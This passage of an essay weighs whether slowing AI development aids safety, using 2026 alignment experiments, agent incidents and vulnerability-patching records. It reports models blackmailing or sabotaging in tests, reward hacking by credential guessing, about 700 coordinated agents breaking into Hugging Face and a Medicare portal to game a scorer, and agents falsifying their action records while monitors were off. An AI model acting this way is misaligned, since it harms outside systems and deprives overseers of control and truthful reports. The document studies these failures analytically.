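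An experiment can avoid this confusion by changing the safety training and leaving the underlying model the same. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4 after the blackmail results. In three tests, the model had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it initially misbehaved in 22 percent of runs. Training it on examples of good behaviour in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the researchers rewrote the examples to include the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3 percent.

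The researchers then trained a model on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These examples looked much less like the tests but worked just as well with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader audit. This is good evidence that research effort matters, because the gain came from learning which kind of training works, which took a series of experiments.

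Greater capability also seems to improve behaviour. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 behaved better than Sonnet 4.6 but worse than the more capable Opus and Mythos models of the same period. It isn't clear how much of that difference came from capability, since the company may have trained the models differently. Greater capability also doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Mythos 5.1 beats Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests but behaves slightly worse.

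Some faults also take time to repair. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and that the model had started to cheat in related exercises. The company removed the faulty exercises from later training runs. With more time, a developer could repeat the affected training before releasing the model. Such faults may be common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of current models' misbehaviour to poor reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

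*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable models have been better aligned, but argues that alignment has improved too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often as the last one but each incident does four times as much damage, the expected damage doubles.

### Research that has to wait for earlier results

Some research is parallel, which means that many teams can share it. Other research is serial, because each step has to wait for the result of the one before. Nobody can repair a failure before someone has found it, or know that a repair lasts until the training that might undo it has finished. If a project contains *s* months of serial work and *p* months of work that *N* equal teams can share, it takes

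*s* + *p* ÷ *N* months.

Suppose a project would take one team 12 months. Three months of that work must be done in sequence, and the other nine can be split evenly among teams. Nine teams would finish in four months, and a million teams would still need slightly more than three. If dangerous models were two months away, no number of extra researchers or AI copies could finish the project in time. With a two-month delay, nine teams could.

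Wen and colleagues hope that thousands of agents working in parallel could compress months of human research into hours. Only work that can be split among agents would speed up this much, and even then, copies of one model tend to duplicate each other's work. When the researchers didn't give their nine agents different starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans.

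The agents in the August experiment also seem to have relied on earlier results. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents read about each other's attempts, the agents closed 17 percent of the sycophancy gap, down from 23 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues warn that harder problems will be slower to study. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because training took only half an hour, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. The 6.4 hours in the August experiment allowed at most about 13 half-hour trials in a row. At three days each, 13 trials would take 39 days. More agents could test more ideas at once, but they couldn't learn from a trial before it ended. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict which experiments will succeed, so researchers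 can skip some of the slow ones. They worry that without such shortcuts, alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

The blackmail problem gives some idea of how long a full cycle takes. Anthropic found the behaviour in the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025. Sonnet 4.5, released four months later, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which followed in November. So even though the failure was easy to recognise and measure, Anthropic took four to six months to go from discovering it to a repair that worked more widely. At that speed, an extra year would allow two or three such cycles. Agents may since have shortened the search for a repair, but developers still need time to train the next model and find out what is wrong with it.

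### Whether findings carry over to more dangerous models

Anthropic's experience with blackmail partly supports Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth studying. Almost all the alignment training for Claude 4 used ordinary conversations. This kind of training had been enough while people mostly used models to chat, but it did not prevent misbehaviour once models could use tools and act on their own. Researchers could hardly have studied this failure in detail before such models existed.

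*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a reason to expect the same thing to happen again. It puts the chance that pretraining alone will produce a model with coherent bad goals at 1 to 5 percent. It argues that the greater danger comes from training models on tasks so long that acquiring resources and power helps them succeed. If that is right, researchers will learn most from models trained this way, and they could spend years studying earlier models and miss the problem.

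However, the August experiment suggests that early work keeps some of its value. Ninety-eight percent of the methods that agents proposed against sycophancy built on a technique published in 2023. The agents also began with a survey of earlier research, and when Chen and colleagues removed it, the agents closed 21 percent of the sycophancy gap instead of 29 percent, again in single runs. Chen and colleagues also relied on earlier work to check the results. They used Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025 and described at the time as "very provisional". So researchers in 2023 could do useful work, even though these methods closed less than a third of the gap and the models in this part of the experiment were small.

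In Gan's model, waiting to pause has an advantage only if research becomes more productive and early findings go out of date. The experiments give some support for both, but they don't show how quickly either happens.

The largest gap may be between models that people can supervise and models that they can't. *Alignment is not solved* describes today's research as working "on easy mode", because humans can still read and understand what models produce. It reports little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, even though Anthropic's supervision research focused on them for much of 2025. It is still optimistic, because humans may not have to align a superintelligence themselves. They could build an AI system that is as good at alignment research as they are and more trustworthy, then let it do the rest.

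Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. They expect the errors to be harder to find than those in human research, because training agents to win human approval leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a result is correct. If the paper is right, checking would limit the pace of alignment research, and more agents would give humans more to check. Extra months would then be most useful to the human reviewers.

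### If safety research slows down too

Carlsmith's worry that restrictions could also hold back alignment research comes down to a ratio. Suppose a rule reduces the speed of capability research to a fraction *a* of what it was, and the speed of safety research to a fraction *b*. Developers then take 1/*a* times as long to reach a dangerous level of capability, and the amount of safety research they complete by then changes by a factor of

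*b* ÷ *a*.

If capability research runs at half speed and safety research is unaffected, developers do twice as much safety research before they build the dangerous model. If both kinds of research run at half speed, developers reach the same model later, know no more about making it safe, and spend longer exposed to the models that come before it. If capability research runs at half speed but safety research falls to 40 percent of its former speed, developers know less about making the model safe when they build it than they would have without the slowdown.

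The ratio depends partly on which research gets the compute. Larsen and Dean's compute cap would raise it, because the company in their example nearly triples the share of its compute that goes to other research, including safety. A ban on all large experiments could lower it. Almost any rule would have allowed the August experiment, since each trial needed one chip for half an hour, but tests on frontier models need much more compute.

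How much a slowdown helps safety research also depends on how much researchers rely on better AI. They would keep the agents they already have but wait longer for more capable ones. *Alignment is not solved* reports that in an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants. The assistants were useful then, but humans were still doing much of the work. If agents take over most safety research, its speed will depend more on how good they are, so slower AI progress will delay the research more.

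The same slowdown would probably set capability research back more than safety research. Chen and colleagues think capability results are easier to check. If so, better agents speed up capability research more, and holding those agents back also slows it more. *b* would then be larger than *a*, and delay would help. The advantage would be small for failures with good benchmarks, where agents already make rapid progress on safety.

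A waiting period could increase the ratio further if safety researchers could use a new model immediately while capability researchers had to wait. But the safety researchers would then be relying on a model whose alignment they had not finished testing.

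## Incident records as a test of whether warnings are noticed and acted on

Developers can only test for failures that somebody has thought of. Other failures are discovered when they happen, and one hope for slower development is that more of them will happen while AI is still too weak to do great damage. A survivable incident lowers later risk only if somebody detects it, those who know about it tell others, investigators work out the cause, and developers or governments change what they do before much more capable systems arrive.

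Extra time helps with only some of these steps. An investigation takes weeks, so it is more likely to finish before the next model appears if development is slower. But extra time doesn't help if nobody has switched the alarm on. AI companies had several serious incidents in 2026, and the dates show which steps took the most time.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises to measure their abilities, and they lacked some of the safeguards it puts on the models it sells. It intended each agent to work alone, with no access to the internet.

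METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve, and they hoped to find clues there about how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but over 90 percent of the 533 already active on the board quickly joined in. They obtained some private data and did little lasting damage.

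The first signs had come two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during a training run, and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. A team at OpenAI saw examples of both in late May, but the people who dealt with the next stage didn't know how significant those examples were. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the agents' message board. OpenAI then resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

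AI agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off their access on 13 July. When it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, after agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Its staff linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July.

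The victim noticed the attack about six days before the developer did. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. Even so, detection was late mainly because the monitors were off and the warning from May hadn't reached the right people. Slower development would not have corrected either mistake.

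### Working out what had happened

The early accounts were incomplete. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had believed one or two agents were involved. Five weeks later, METR reported that about 700 were involved and that they were mostly trying to understand the scorer, not steal the answers.

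A company that thinks it has one cheating agent might respond only by hiding the answers better. If hundreds of agents have recruited one another, the company also has to teach them to refuse instructions from agents that have no authority over them. OpenAI is now building training exercises to teach this.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over two and a half weeks. They had planned to stay for two days but returned twice for more data and experiments. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes and sometimes accepted the attackers' version of events. They also ran out of time to repeat some earlier analyses on the full data. Of the five steps, investigation would most clearly have benefited from extra weeks.

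But AI also makes investigation faster. METR thinks it could not have done its work in the time available without AI, and Hugging Face reports that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked processing of the attack data, so it used a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. Slower AI progress would give investigators more time but delay better tools.

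Extra time would not have widened the scope of what METR could investigate. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked and whether the planned fixes were adequate. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account of these questions, which matter most for preventing a recurrence.

### From disclosure to the September statements

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research machines where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let work resume gradually. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

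OpenAI also extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm, they should stop the activity. OpenAI began these costly changes within weeks.

The incident was only one reason for them. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models for such a reason. In February, by contrast, Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause training if it could no longer control its models.

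Other people in the industry took longer to respond. Altman soon said on a podcast that companies "may have to pace" development so that society could strengthen its defences (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Employees published the *Pacing the Frontier* statement on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

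The chief executives acted together only on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. and that an hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction that evening. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

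Anthropic made the firmest promise that day. It committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts with continuing access much like an employee's, who would check its safety practices and report incidents. The following week OpenAI announced a system for tracking, investigating and disclosing its models' misbehaviour. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and six-week training delay followed on 30 November. It is hard to say how much of this the incident caused. Amodei cited it as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down, but no single incident prompted the November delay.

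Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw OpenAI's summer pause as a good sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she describes pacing as companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not as a fixed delay. Axios adds that nothing guarantees companies will take that time, and that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI.

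### The Medicare breach and Anthropic's incidents

An earlier incident got much less attention at first. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the response through documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff found the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

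Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, which conflicts with the June date in the later timeline. The agent took no personal information, and the government described the data as not particularly sensitive. The government closed the portal, set up a taskforce and began an inquiry that would consider criminal charges. The breach also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

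The Medicare breach came three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In both, agents without the usual safeguards broke into outside systems when they couldn't complete a task. If OpenAI had noticed the first incident in June, it would have had a reason to turn on its monitors before the second. It probably found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search its records. If AI had advanced more slowly, the Hugging Face attack might have come later, leaving the Medicare breach hidden for longer.

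The pace of AI had little to do with the remaining delay after OpenAI recorded the breach. The company waited at least 29 days to tell the victim, and then wrote to a generic address. It published its report on the Hugging Face incident during that wait.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents that Anthropic had disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. In each, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

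Anthropic made its first disclosure nine days after OpenAI's. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure may have encouraged Anthropic to examine its own records, which is how warnings should help reduce risk. The last disclosure came three days before Amodei's essay, which mentions Anthropic's incidents only briefly and calls them less severe.

All these agents were running inside AI companies, so delaying a model's release would not have prevented the incidents. Outsiders usually could not find out which company was responsible. Whether anyone learns of such warnings depends largely on what developers monitor and choose to disclose.

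### How the delays compare with the gaps between models

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face:** first signs seen at OpenAI to security alert | Late May to 19 July 2026 | About 54 days |
| Break-in to security alert | 11 to 19 July | 8 days |
| Alert to OpenAI's disclosure | 19 to 21 July | 2 days |
| Disclosure to full reports | 21 July to 26 August | 36 days |
| Disclosure to chief executives' statements | 21 July to 12 September | 53 days |
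| Disclosure to Anthropic's waiting period and training delay | 21 July to 30 November | 132 days |
| **Medicare:** breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email to public announcement | 10 to 24 September | 14 days |
| **Model releases:** Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | May to September 2025 | About 4 months |
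| Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | September to November 2025 | About 2 months |
| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | June to September 2026 | About 3 months |

OpenAI published a full explanation about three months after the first signs, roughly the usual gap between major Claude models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in the same month that the chief executives called for a slower pace. It had removed the exercises that rewarded password-guessing, but only from later training runs. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026), two weeks before Anthropic announced its training delay.

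These gaps don't mean every response came too late, because one new model is rarely the difference between a minor incident and a catastrophe. If Amodei was right in September that a swarm able to take over the internet was 6 to 12 months away, it would arrive 8 to 14 months after the July attack. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay more than four months after the attack, and Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

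### Whether fast progress gives just as much warning

An obvious reply is that fast progress also produces warnings, and produces them sooner. Suppose that AI stays at a risky but survivable level for *T* months, that serious incidents happen at random once every *m* months on average, and that people need *D* months after an incident to change course. If *T* is at least *D*, the chance of a warning early enough to act on is

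1 − e^(−(*T* − *D*) ÷ *m*).

Suppose slow progress keeps AI at this level for six months, with an incident every three months on average. Fast progress takes AI through the same level in three months, but companies run more agents, so there is an incident every month and a half. In both cases, people can expect two incidents.

| Time needed to respond | Chance of a timely warning, fast progress | Chance of a timely warning, slow progress |
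|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 63% |
| 1 month | 74% | 81% |

Slow progress produces no more warnings, but it helps a great deal if people need three months to respond and much less if they need only one. Shortening the response by a month improves the chance of a timely warning exactly as much as adding a month at a given level of capability.

The 2026 incidents suggest that companies could save a lot of time without slowing down. OpenAI could have run its existing monitors on every test, passed on the warning from May and phoned the Australian government in August. Together, these actions might have saved weeks or months. Investigating 1,200 agents, retraining a model and getting rival companies to agree are much harder to speed up, so the argument for delay is stronger for these later steps.

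The calculation also assumes that people do respond to an incident, however long it takes them. Research on disasters gives reasons to doubt that.

### When alarming events lead to change

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, uncommon and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States and found that a disaster's effect depended on more than the damage. An organised community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for policies they had already worked out. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and hurricanes led to less discussion of how to prevent damage.

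*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (Kingdon, 1984) describes how an event opens a "policy window", a short period in which politicians want to act. They rarely have time to invent a solution, so they choose among proposals that already exist. On this account, delay before an incident can be valuable even if nobody uses it to study AI, because people can use it to have measures ready when politicians want to act.

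The response to the Hugging Face incident partly fits this pattern. METR published a proposal for independent investigations on 28 July and the next day agreed on one with OpenAI. Anthropic could promise embedded evaluators quickly because banking supervision provided a model and METR already had people who could do the work. But no one had tested a scheme for slowing several rival companies together, and the chief executives' general agreement on pacing took much longer to lead to any limit on development.

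The official response to an incident also seems to depend on who was harmed. The Medicare breach was far smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but its victim was a government, which could open an inquiry and draft a law. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to the police and then worked with OpenAI on the repairs. An incident that embarrasses a ministry may therefore lead to more official action than one that reveals a greater technical danger.

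People learn especially little from near misses. In experiments reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), people judged the manager of a space mission that had escaped disaster by luck about as favourably as one whose mission had simply succeeded, and rated both much higher than one whose mission had failed. The incidents of 2026 hurt nobody, so people could easily make the same mistake about them. Amodei warns against this in his essay, arguing that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe.

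### How warnings lose their force

Repeated incidents can make people less worried. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the years before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the seals in shuttle rocket boosters after earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back safely, they became more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

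AI companies could follow the same pattern. OpenAI notes that models have cheated on their tasks for at least a decade, which may be one reason the signs in May didn't seem urgent. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. The report came out in May, but the chief executives called for a slower pace only after the far more dramatic attack in July. Slower development would make this problem worse if it meant more months of small incidents without serious consequences.

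People can also attribute a warning to one company's mistakes, and this is partly right, since OpenAI had left its monitors off and Anthropic had misconfigured its tests. But such mistakes are common, and a safe model would not have attacked strangers' computers because of a badly configured test. Amodei thinks every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. The similar cases at Anthropic support his view, although the companies' different testing methods make it hard to tell whose models are worse.

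The most serious danger is that more capable systems will hide the evidence. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and that about 7 percent had falsified small parts of it. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Most of what METR caught was obvious, and it can't rule out that it missed subtler cases. Investigators could reconstruct the attack largely because the agents had written down their reasoning in readable language.

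If later models conceal their reasoning, there may be fewer visible warnings just as the danger grows. Extra time doesn't help people respond to an incident they never discover. Delay would be more useful earlier, while agents still leave readable evidence and researchers can use known incidents to test their monitors. The shortage of warnings could also mislead a regulator who planned to relax a limit once incidents became rare.

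### Who decides what a warning means

Some critics think AI companies used the incident to gain control over their own regulation. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to control the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic took small steps in November that partly met his challenge.

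In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that his company already does. Karpf would rather have regulators enforce existing law more aggressively and make companies liable for the harm their products cause.

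Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. They would work beside people who earn several times as much, at a company that might later hire them. Bank supervisors have influence because they are there by law, and a bank that ignores them can be punished. He expects evaluators without that legal backing to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

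METR's work at OpenAI gives his criticism some support. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove unpublished information from the report. METR acknowledges that while editing the report it considered whether harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It stands by its conclusions, and it published embarrassing findings, including the true scale of the attack. But it could study the agents' behaviour only because OpenAI allowed it to, and it had no power to find out why OpenAI had missed the signs in May.

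## Vulnerability and patching records as a test of security hardening

In April 2026, before Altman called for time to strengthen society's defences, Anthropic tried to give defenders some time by sharing its best hacking model with them and keeping it from the public for about nine weeks. Vulnerability and patching records since then show how much defenders can repair in a few months and how far attackers' tools can advance in the same period.

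### Nine weeks of restricted access

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and a patch is a code change that repairs it. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It kept the model off general sale and set up Project Glasswing to give access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 more, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

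On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A week earlier, the company had written that it did not have safeguards strong enough for such a release and knew of no other developer that did. The US government made Anthropic withdraw the model on 12 June and let it return on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

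Nine weeks is less than the software industry usually allows for fixing a single flaw. By convention, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A flaw that a Glasswing partner found on the first day could have stayed secret until 6 July, four weeks after Fable 5 came out.

### How many flaws developers repaired

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software in the project's first month, but it gives no total for repairs. Some partners clearly worked fast. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

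The record is fuller for open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used its models to search these projects for flaws and reported flaws to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the company's public count as of May, and Anthropic (2026) updated the count in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
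|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, maintainers patched about 3.2 flaws a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

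The real backlog is probably less alarming. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some describe flaws that don't exist. Maintainers also repair some flaws without announcing it. Many flaws are less severe than Claude rated them. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

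Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's figures were inconsistent. Anthropic's summary counted 421 patched flaws at the time, but its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Maintainers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, so Glasswing did not contribute to those repairs. The longer Anthropic takes to report flaws, the more of them maintainers will fix first.

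### What the restriction added

Some of the other repairs might also have happened without a restricted release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines finding flaws and exploiting them separately. It combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

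Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for such a large search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that developers had already checked with several AI tools.

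If Epoch AI is right, defenders spent the nine weeks mostly on work that older models could already do, while the restriction kept attackers from using the ability that had improved most. The restriction would then have helped mainly by protecting systems during repairs. The money to search for vulnerabilities could have come earlier, without delaying a model.

### Why a repair takes longer than a discovery

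| Step | What takes the time | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Searching large amounts of code | Several partners find flaws more than ten times as fast |
| Checking and reporting it | Experts reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is | Fewer false alarms, but people still do the checking |
| Writing a patch | Maintainers design and test a change | Many companies use AI to patch their own code |
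| Installing the patch | Users test it and choose a time to interrupt their systems | Little so far |

Finding flaws used to limit the whole process, but now checking them, patching them and installing the patches do. Suppose that finding a flaw takes 30 days, checking it 14, patching it 14 and installing the patch 45, for a total of 103 days. If AI makes finding flaws ten times as fast, the total falls only to 76 days, and the same people may have ten times as many flaws to check.

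By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 through this route. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, but the company acknowledges that many are real flaws it lacks the capacity to report. Some maintainers had also asked it to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. By late May, they had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but if that average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slow ones.

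Companies repair their own code faster than open-source maintainers do. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. A company can tell its staff to approve a patch, but a volunteer may have a full-time job elsewhere and has to read a stranger's report first. Volunteers can also speed up with enough support. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand security patches in October.

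A patch protects nobody until people install it, and Anthropic warns that its count of patches doesn't show whether they have. The share of the danger that defenders remove is roughly

share of flaws found × share of those patched × share of machines updated.

If defenders find 90 percent of the flaws an attacker could use, patch half of them, and get the patches onto 60 percent of machines, they have closed 27 percent of the openings. Finding every flaw would raise that to only 30 percent, while patching every flaw they already find would raise it to 54 percent.

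Extra time would therefore help most with the steps that depend on people, but it would help little where nobody intends to install the update.

### How fast attack capability rose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well they can carry out cyberattacks. In one test, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and the model could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower. Epoch AI notes that the version given to Glasswing partners later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

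AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The network followed many expert-recommended practices and had no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds the times and costs.

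| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In less than eight months, the best result went from occasional success against a weak network to consistent success against a strong one. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. A model meets that standard if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help in many well-defended real systems that OpenAI considers critical.

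The test was still easier for the models than attacking a real company would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the earlier Astra model on real software and hardware. The model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

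AISI also measures the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete on its own. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Its February estimate, given in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, was 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would roughly triple in eight months instead of doubling. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that spring, then far exceeded both trends.

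### Whether more attacks followed

Software companies issued patches at record rates over the summer as vulnerabilities were discovered faster, but as late as 3 November British officials had seen no corresponding increase in exploitation. This may mean that the patches worked, that attackers were slow to adopt the new tools, or that nobody had noticed the attacks yet.

By 24 November, however, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers used no new weaknesses and mostly combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

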